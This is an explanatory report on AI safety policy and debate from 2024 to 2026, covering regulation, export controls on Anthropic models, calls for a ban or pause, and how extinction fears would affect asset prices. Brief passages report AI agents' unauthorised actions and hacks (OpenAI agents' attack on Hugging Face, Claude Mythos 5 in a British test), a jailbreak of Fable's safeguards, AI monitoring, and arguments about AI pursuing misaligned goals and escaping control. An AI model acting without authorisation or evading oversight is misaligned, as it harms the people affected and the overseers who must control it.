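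Under the final Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce any such risk, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, with fines to follow a year later. A voluntary code that helps companies comply lists four risks to assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. European law thus covers the risk of losing control of AI, but most of the Act exists to protect consumers and fundamental rights.

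China's government signed the Bletchley Declaration and has often called for international cooperation on AI. In September 2024 a national standards committee published a safety framework that covers the possibility of AI escaping human control. That November, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China's binding rules of 2023 had much more to do with political control than with human survival. They required companies that offer chatbots to the public to pass security reviews and keep the output in line with "core socialist values".

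Americans who opposed regulation mostly mentioned China as a competitor that would not slow down. Sunak, by contrast, argued that no serious strategy could leave China out, and he said the declaration had proved his critics wrong. The declaration showed that China would sign a statement of shared concern, which is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to inspections or a limit on training.

### The veto of SB 1047

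In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the first serious American attempt at binding AI safety rules. Most of the big AI companies are based in California. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the Statement on AI Risk, so people who feared extinction from AI were directly involved.

The bill focused on large disasters short of extinction. AGORA's copy of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defines "critical harm" as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also includes damage on that scale by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. The bill covered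 models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a detailed safety plan and be able to shut everything down promptly, including the training. Releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm would have been illegal. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued violators.

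Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. That position was compatible with Altman's request to the Senate, but Congress showed no sign of acting.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that there was a problem to solve and told legislators that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he had three main objections to the bill. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give people a false sense of security because smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. It applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. And it was not based on enough evidence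 about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

The objection about evidence was reasonable in 2024, when no known model had come close to causing a critical harm. The objection about small models is weaker, because it is at least as good an argument for a broader law as for no law. The objection about settings makes sense for harms such as unfair decisions by hiring software, but a model that can help someone make a virus is dangerous wherever it is used. Newsom also began his letter by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation. It is unclear how much these concerns influenced his decision.

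Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement released through the California Senate.

### Trump's repeal and the Paris summit

Donald Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as he had promised during his campaign. The Republican platform had blamed the order for hindering innovation and imposing left-wing ideas. The repeal ended the order's reporting duties, and the law firm Linklaters took it as a sign that the new administration wanted to regulate AI more lightly. The administration kept the American safety institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

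In February 2025 France held the third summit in the series, in Paris. The hosts called it the AI Action Summit, leaving "safety" out of the title, and gave much of the programme to investment and jobs. Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also suspected regulatory capture, meaning rules designed to serve the firms they regulate. He said that when a large established company asks for safety rules, people should ask whether those rules are for the public's benefit or the company's.

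About sixty countries, including China, signed the final declaration. The United States and Britain refused. Vance objected to regulation that would hold American companies back, while the British government said the text did not adequately address national security. Days later Britain renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would concentrate on crime and national security rather than on bias or freedom of speech.

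In Paris, Vance was concerned with who would lead the AI industry, and he did not really argue that the extinction warnings were false. The question of leadership had become more pressing two weeks earlier, when a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors.

### The fight over state laws

With little federal action, the states became the main source of American AI law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill with a clause that would stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the clause said fifty different sets of rules would slow companies down and help China.

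The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had questioned Altman about Garth Brooks in 2023, tried to negotiate a shorter, narrower version, then led the effort to delete it. She wanted to save a law Tennessee had since passed to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and state laws protecting children online. Many governors and state attorneys general did not want to lose their powers. Some opponents said that nobody could know what AI would be able to do in ten years, but the main arguments were about children, artists and states' rights. Senators were less united than the margin suggests. By the time of the vote the clause was clearly going to lose, and even its chief sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it.

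California then tried again. After his veto Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended transparency, reporting of incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, along those lines. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, calls it the first law in the country on the safety of frontier AI. The Center for AI Safety's own AI Safety Newsletter, in *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, described it as the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, and a comparison of the two bears that out:

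| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage | Around 50 people killed or injured, or $1 billion of damage |
| Safety plan | Publish it, with redactions, and follow it | The same, for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published summary of the risks |
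| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |

SB 53 still treats loss of control as a danger in its own right. Developers must report losing control of a model if somebody is injured or property is badly damaged, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*. Groups worried about AI going rogue supported the bill, as did a large trade union and a campaign for tighter oversight of technology companies, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. People who feared extinction helped to pass SB 53, but they needed allies who supported it for other reasons. The resulting law requires disclosure rather than imposing limits.

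New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 in a form that would have forbidden the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of disaster. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after they agreed to bring it much closer to California's law, though companies will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of the 15 days California allows. Illinois passed a transparency law in 2026.

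The same December, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. He cited competition with China. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress to override them, which the Senate had refused to do in July.

### Mythos and the order of June 2026

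In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give its new model, Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The announcement caused alarm in Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Officials who had dismissed warnings about superintelligence could easily imagine a hostile country or criminal gang using such a model against banks and power stations.

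Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and others in the technology industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a narrower version on 2 June.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directed officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and the defence of secret networks, would then decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they gave it to other trusted partners. The government would help pick those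 partners, so that hospitals, banks and utilities could repair their systems before attackers got hold of similar tools. The order states that nothing in this scheme authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, called this a "marked change" from Trump's largely hands-off approach. The tone certainly changed, but Taft, another law firm, notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already been submitting models to the Commerce Department's centre for testing. Trump's order offered officials early access to the models themselves, whereas Biden's had required only reports about them. But Trump's scheme was voluntary and covered only hacking, while Biden's reports were compulsory and also covered weapons and loss of control.

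In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published that June, Dario Amodei welcomed the order as a step but wanted stricter regulation, closer to that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Under his proposal, independent experts would have to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research automated enough to speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei said Anthropic had asked only for transparency in earlier years because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and rules written too early might have missed the ones that mattered. In his view, Mythos had since shown that the risks were real. It had done so for hacking at least, but he wrote only that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind".

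### Did the government withdraw Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic released two stronger models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later nobody outside the company could use either, and reports spread that the US government had ordered their withdrawal.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a directive under export-control law to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two of its models, whether inside or outside the United States. The company explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to turn the models off for everyone to be sure of complying, presumably because it had no quick way of checking its customers' citizenship. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive. The firm knew of no earlier case in which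 the government had used export controls in this way.

The government's reasons are known mainly from Anthropic, which had an interest in making them look weak. The company said the letter gave no details, but it understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said this had turned up only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other companies' public models could find them too. It argued that almost no developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. The company repeated that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

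On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called an 18-day standoff. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

The action was the most forceful any American government had yet taken against an AI model, and as far as outsiders can tell, the reason was hacking. It was also hard to reconcile with the order Trump had signed on 2 June, which disclaimed any mandatory licence for releasing a new model, because ten days later Anthropic needed a licence to let a Canadian use one.

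## 2025 to August 2026: calls for a ban and for a slower pace

By the summer of 2026 no major government had banned the development of superintelligence. Many campaigners, who had asked for a pause in 2023, were now calling for an outright ban. The AI companies also changed their positions, though later and by less. In January 2026 the head of Anthropic still thought stopping AI development was untenable. By early September both Anthropic and OpenAI had interrupted some of their own training, and both wanted the US government to help create a way for everyone to slow down together.

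### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit organisation, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about how superintelligence might arrive. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that concentrates on building AI to speed up AI research. By early 2026 its systems let it make progress on algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it would without them. In mid-2026 China's government merges its best AI researchers into one group and considers stealing OpenBrain's model. By January 2027 a newer model can triple the pace of research, and over the rest of that year AI overtakes people at every mental task.

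The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. In the first, a superintelligence outwits world leaders and destroys humanity, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors presented the scenario as a forecast, not a recommendation. They based it on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

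Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), months after playing down safety in Paris. Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Sam Altman in 2023, called it a "work of fiction". Some people who were more worried than Kokotajlo thought the scenario was too hopeful. A researcher at Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) admired it but wrote in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that only the race ending was realistic, because the slowdown ending depended on "wildly optimistic miracles".

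Many readers took the title as a firm prediction. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to match people at most mental work, but thought it more likely than not that this would happen later. They added a note saying so in November 2025. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has charted how their forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier again in the first months of 2026.

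That summer, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) compared the forecasters' story with events and found that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the speed they had described. As far as the forecasters could tell, China's government had not merged the country's AI projects. Their biggest error was to expect the public to care more about AI than one survey showed, though they suspected that they had picked a poor measure. The forecasters assessed their own forecast, and the result depends on which measures they include. It is also weak evidence about extinction, because everything frightening in the story happens after 2026, and they had warned from the start that their forecast was much better grounded up to the end of that year than afterwards.

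### The book and a draft treaty

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argue that superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it with methods even remotely like today's. Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals by hand, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. The book compares this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet things because sugar contains energy. People then invented sweeteners that contain almost none. Similarly, the book argues, an AI might pursue something that only resembled its developers' wishes during training, and once it was powerful enough, it would have no reason to keep people alive.

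The comparison with evolution shows how training could go wrong, but it is weaker support for the title's claim that everyone would die. Unlike evolution, developers can look ahead, test a model and correct mistakes by training it again. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only if people would survive a failure.

Their colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty that does not depend on such certainty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, since governments take strict precautions against far smaller risks. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. It would sort training runs by the number of operations they use:

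- above 10²⁴, training would be illegal;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and inspectors would monitor the work;
- below 10²², anyone could train a model freely.

The upper limit is about a twentieth of the compute that researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones on the scale of 2023's largest.

To enforce the limits, intelligence agencies and police would have to find the world's AI chips, using sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's leading H100s would have to keep them in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 running at full speed would take about two years to reach the upper limit. Inspectors would at first need to visit the chips in person, because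 reliable built-in monitoring does not yet exist.

The most controversial part of the treaty is a ban on some research. Each year, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third of the previous year's level. After five years at that rate, a legal training run could achieve what would now take a run more than 200 times larger. Scher and colleagues would therefore forbid research that leads towards superintelligence. They think few enough people can do this research to make monitoring them feasible, probably thousands or tens of thousands. They concede that the treaty would give up America's lead, impose costs on financial markets and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse, but they argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater danger to freedom.

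A 10% risk of extinction is enormous, and Scher and colleagues are right that no other industry would be allowed to take such a risk. But the case for their treaty also depends on how much it would reduce that risk. If one reckless country evaded a ban that cautious countries obeyed, the world might be no safer. Scher and colleagues accept that enforcement could fail, and that governments do not yet have the will to try.

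### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement whose signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence. They want the ban to stay in place until most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The demand for public support, which was new, would entitle people to refuse superintelligence even if scientists knew how to make it safe.

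Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as they had signed earlier warnings, but the other names were more surprising. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and once America's most senior military officer, also signed, as did two evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry and Meghan, and the musician will.i.am. The statement had more than 15,000 signatures on its first day, and the Future of Life Institute later put the total at 134,015.

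Signatories disagree about whether they asked for a ban. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described the statement as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause of 2023. Russell said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Which description fits depends on how hard the conditions are to meet. Russell's is accurate if alignment turns out to be easy, but the prohibition is permanent if scientists never agree. The statement does not specify how to measure public support or how broad the scientific consensus must be, which matters in a field where Hinton and Yann LeCun hold opposite views.

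It also does not say which training runs would be illegal. A law would probably have to rely on a compute limit, as with the 2023 pause. A low limit, like the one in the MIRI treaty, would also ban ordinary commercial models, while a high one might let somebody build superintelligence by accident. Several signatories, including the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, said they wanted AI tools for curing diseases but not superintelligence, though a single general model might be both.

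### Hunger strikes, marches and attacks

Some activists also went on hunger strike. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Trazzi wanted DeepMind to promise publicly that it would stop developing frontier models if every other major company did so too. The strikes lasted from one week to several and ended without the strikers getting what they wanted, although Anthropic made a similar conditional offer in June 2026.

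A few hundred people marched past AI companies' offices in London in February 2026, and a similar march took place in San Francisco in March. These were large protests by the movement's standards. AI 2027, the scenario by Kokotajlo and others, describes a protest of 10,000 people against AI in Washington by the end of 2026.

In November 2025 OpenAI told its staff in San Francisco to stay inside after a reported threat from a former member of the protest group Stop AI. The group said it had expelled him for assaulting another member and had warned the police. In April 2026 an attacker threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested a suspect. The protest group PauseAI condemned the attack. Yudkowsky and others have long argued that such violence is wrong, and also useless because other companies and countries would carry on developing AI.

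### Anthropic asks for a brake

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made much the same point about a voluntary halt in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026. He wrote that the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. He argued that if one company stopped, others would do the same work almost as quickly, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He wanted to deny China advanced chips so that democracies would have more time to build AI carefully.

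By contrast, in *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June by Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told CNN that his position was like driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026).

The post's main argument was that recursive self-improvement had begun in a limited form. Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company added to its main codebase in May. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark said this almost certainly exaggerated the productivity gain. In one experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between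 the starting performance and the best achievable. The agents closed 97%, for about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

This is good evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, but not that the research could run without people. Favaro and Clark said it could not yet do so and might never. They worried that if it did, small faults in today's models could grow as each model built its successor, until people lost control.

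Anthropic expected to slow down or pause only if other companies near the frontier did so too, and only if everyone could check. In its post, Anthropic argued that without such an agreement, a pause by one company would mostly change who was ahead. Some news reports made the request sound bolder than it was. For example, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that the company was urging an industry-wide pause.

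Compliance with a pause would be hard to check because, unlike missile silos, which can be counted from above, a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre, and the chips have many legitimate uses. A company that cheated while its rivals kept their word could take the lead. Favaro and Clark also pointed out that a credible pause needs rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides. They cited the treaty that removed American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles as proof that countries can verify such agreements, but noted that trust and inspection methods had taken decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* called the proposal an extremely complex form of arms control.

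Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, made a simpler suggestion in a post that Willison (2026) quoted. He said that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Howard did not want a slowdown, but he thought that Anthropic, which used its best model for such research, should follow the logic of its own warning. He claimed that the frontier could not advance under his rule. That is too strong, because a rival could use the best model to build a better one, and the rule would then apply to the rival. But his criticism of Anthropic is fair, because the company was calling for a slower pace while using its own model to speed up its research.

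Anthropic's position had changed less since January than it seemed. Amodei had said that stopping would not work because others would continue, and the company agreed in its June post. But it now treated this as a problem that people might solve, and promised to research how.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July, employees of several competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools and institutions for slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of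 the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, and Pachocki also called for voluntary slowdowns. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed too, although no leader of Meta had signed the Statement on AI Risk in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. Altman said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

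akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the first day's list, which has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Nearly half worked at Anthropic. The list includes Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's stress-testing of alignment, and Joe Carlsmith, who wrote about power-seeking AI before he joined. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a rough count of the share of each company's staff who had signed by that evening: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The headcounts came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are approximate. Most employees did not sign, but a much larger share of the best-known researchers did. By 4 August the total had passed 1,300, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, had given his support in Gottheimer (2026), *STATEMENT*.

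A week before the statement appeared, OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and several people inside and outside the companies, including Altman, cited the incident as a reason to take a slowdown more seriously. The signatories wanted different things from the statement. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought governments might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. His colleague Vie McCoy opposed stopping and promised to fight any attempt at a permanent pause. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought that having the option of a slowdown was "obviously good".

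They asked the government for help because they did not think a company could slow down alone. Axios compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma. Two companies would both be safer if both slowed down, but either can win the market by racing while the other slows, and loses its customers if it slows while the other races. Each therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up worse off than if both had slowed. Verification helps because each company can then slow down on condition that the other does too. Someone must still punish cheating, or make sure that a cheat gains little before the others respond.

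Antitrust law is another obstacle. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned it when he explained why he had signed. Competition authorities normally object when rivals agree to delay their products, so even companies that trusted each other might need the government's permission.

Nate Soares thought the statement was far too mild. He welcomed the admission that capabilities might outrun control, but objected to the opening line, in which the signatories say AI could create a dramatically better future but that this is not guaranteed. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising the better commutes it might bring. He also thought "security measures" would be useless against a superintelligence. Mowshowitz agreed that the language was soft, but thought stronger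 wording would have lost many of the names that made the statement matter. The signatories' disagreements support his view, since McCoy and Carroll could hardly both have signed a text that said whether AI development should ever stop.

### The August pauses

Within weeks of the statement, two companies reported that they had paused some training. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI did not say that it had stopped the earlier stage, in which a model learns to predict text, although Fortune's headline, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), suggested a complete halt. OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold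 when the post appeared, with no date for starting it.

OpenAI said it paused because of the July incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for hacking in the company's own safety policy. During the pause, it isolated its research computers and extended its monitoring. Automated systems now watch for dangerous behaviour, and staff are expected to stop the work if they cannot rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watched. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* quotes a post in which Altman said he expected "confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress".

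About two weeks later Anthropic said it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after incidents of its own that included unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 during a British government test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some people in the industry saw both pauses as a result of the July statement. The timing fits that view, but both companies also had security problems urgent enough to justify a pause.

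The pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work for a few weeks, even while preparing to sell shares to the public. In 2023 no leading company had announced one. But each company chose for itself what to stop and when to resume, and outsiders could not check. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than one-off decisions.

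### How a ban, a pause and pacing differ

People often use "ban", "pause" and "slowdown" as if they meant the same thing, and some proposals do mix them. Anthropic's June offer covered both slowing and pausing. The main versions differ as follows:

| | Ban | Pause | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading examples | Statement on Superintelligence; the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | The 2023 letter; PauseAI | *Pacing the Frontier* |
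| When it starts | Now | Now | If progress becomes too fast for safety work |
| How long it lasts | Until there is scientific consensus and public support; under the treaty, perhaps decades | At least six months in the letter; until training is safe for PauseAI | As long as safety work needs; training continues at a slower rate |
| How others check | The treaty has chip tracking, inspections and limits on research | Public and verifiable, with few details in the letter | Experts still have to develop the tools |
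| China | Joint leader of the treaty | PauseAI wants an international halt; supporters of the letter thought six months too short for China to catch up | Part of an international effort, with no terms yet |

The deepest disagreement is about when to act. Scher and colleagues think it would be a mistake to prepare a way to slow or stop AI development and then wait to use it, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once somebody has trained such a model, governments have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another. Chips also spread to more places each year, which makes them harder to find. Before the July incident, Mowshowitz thought it was too early to force companies to slow down, because the tools for doing so were poor and a badly designed slowdown could do harm. He wanted governments to start preparing at once so that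 they would have better tools if needed.

Pacing is easier to sign up to than a ban, but in one respect it may be harder to enforce. Under a strict ban, an inspector who finds a large training run has found a violation. Pacing allows large runs, so the inspector has to judge whether they are making AI more capable too quickly. That requires an agreed measure of capability and an agreed speed limit, and the July statement has neither. A ban, however, must hold for much longer, while algorithms improve and the temptation to cheat grows.

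In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed something in between, a verified slowdown agreed by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Several companies in several countries would keep developing AI, slowly and in the open. To let outsiders check their work, they would share everything except their models' weights. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending the right policy even to an audience that would probably not listen.

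All these plans would eventually need China's cooperation. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Opponents of a slowdown see that short lead as a reason to keep going, while supporters see it as a reason to negotiate. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, thought an agreement between the two countries would be enough to begin with. But the four companies that supplied most of the signatures were all American, and they petitioned their own government.

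## What prices should show if investors feared extinction

People who expect the world to end soon have less reason to save for old age. Economists have used this idea to work out how fear of extinction should affect financial markets. The real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation, is the best place to look for this effect. AI companies' share prices get far more attention but are harder to interpret.

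### From saving to interest rates

The argument comes from Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, who apply a textbook result about saving to AI. Suppose somebody is deciding whether to spend $100 now or lend it for a year and spend the proceeds. Three things make the later spending worth less to them:

1. Impatience. Most people would rather have something now than in a year. Call this ρ, and suppose it is 1% a year.
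2. The extinction hazard, which is the probability per year that humanity ends, given that it has survived so far. Call it h. Savings are useless if nobody is alive to spend them.
3. Growth. Someone who will be richer next year will get less benefit from an extra dollar then. How much less depends on their aversion to uneven consumption, γ. If γ is 1, a person who becomes 1% richer values an extra dollar about 1% less. If γ is 2, they value it about 2% less.

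They will lend only if the interest makes up for all three. If the rate were any lower, too many people would want to borrow and too few to lend, and the rate would rise until the two sides matched. So:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + extinction hazard + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth)

or r ≈ ρ + h + γg.

The exact version compares the value of spending a dollar today with that of spending the 1 + r dollars it becomes if lent for a year. The lender marks down the later amount for impatience, the chance of extinction and being richer by then. Under the usual mathematical model of preferences, the two values are equal when 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ / (1 − h). When ρ, h and g are small, this is very close to the simple sum.

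If impatience is 1%, growth is 2%, γ is 1 and there is no extinction hazard, the real interest rate is 3%. Chow and colleagues also consider AI that does what people want and raises growth to 30% a year. The same formula then gives a rate of 31%, far above anything in their data.

### A 10% chance over ten years

Suppose investors come to believe that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, with the same risk each year. That yearly risk h must satisfy (1 − h)^10 = 0.9, so it is about 1.05%. Real interest rates should therefore rise by about one percentage point, from 3% to a little over 4%.

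An inflation-proof government bond that makes a single payment in ten years, worth $100 in today's money, costs about $74 at a 3% interest rate. With the extinction hazard, it would cost about $67, or 10% less, because there is a 10% chance that the owner will not be alive to collect. If the hazard continued at the same rate, a thirty-year bond of the same kind would lose about 27% of its value.

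Shares can lose more because they are claims on profits that may continue forever. A simple formula prices a share at its yearly dividend divided by the gap between the return investors require and the dividend's growth rate. If investors require 6% and dividends grow by 2%, the price is 1/(6% − 2%), or 25 times the dividend. Adding the hazard to the required return lowers the price to about 20 times the dividend, a fall of roughly a fifth. This assumes that the danger never passes. If it lasted only ten years, the share would lose 8% or 9%.

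The hazard in this formula is narrower than existential risk because it covers only outcomes in which nobody is left to use the money. If people permanently lost control to AI systems but kept their lives and savings, bonds might still be worth owning, though they would not be if the AI systems ignored human property.

When investors fear a collapse that people would survive, such as a terrible recession, they buy government bonds because they want safe assets that will pay out during it. This lowers real interest rates. Fear of extinction gives them no such reason to buy bonds, because extinction would make even safe assets worthless to their owners.

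### Telling one fear from another

Asset prices offer a way to tell fear of extinction from fear that the AI boom will slow down. If investors became more afraid of extinction, long-lived assets such as long-term government bonds and shares in chip makers, supermarkets and software firms should fall together. Bonds due in a few months should hardly move.

Fear of slower AI spending should have a more uneven effect. Much of the money in the boom goes into long-lived equipment, mostly data centres and chips, and suppliers lose orders if that spending slows. Companies whose products AI was threatening to replace may gain, because they have more time. Long-term government bonds may rise too, since slower growth means lower real interest rates.

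Investors can also fear that AI will succeed so well that it destroys jobs and the companies that depend on well-paid workers. The three fears should look roughly like this:

| | Extinction | Slower AI spending | Mass job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term inflation-proof government bonds | Fall | Steady or rise | Rise |
| Chip makers and data-centre builders | Fall | Fall most | Could go either way |
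| Firms whose products AI may replace | Fall | May rise | Fall most |
| Other shares | Fall | Little change | Fall if customers lose income |

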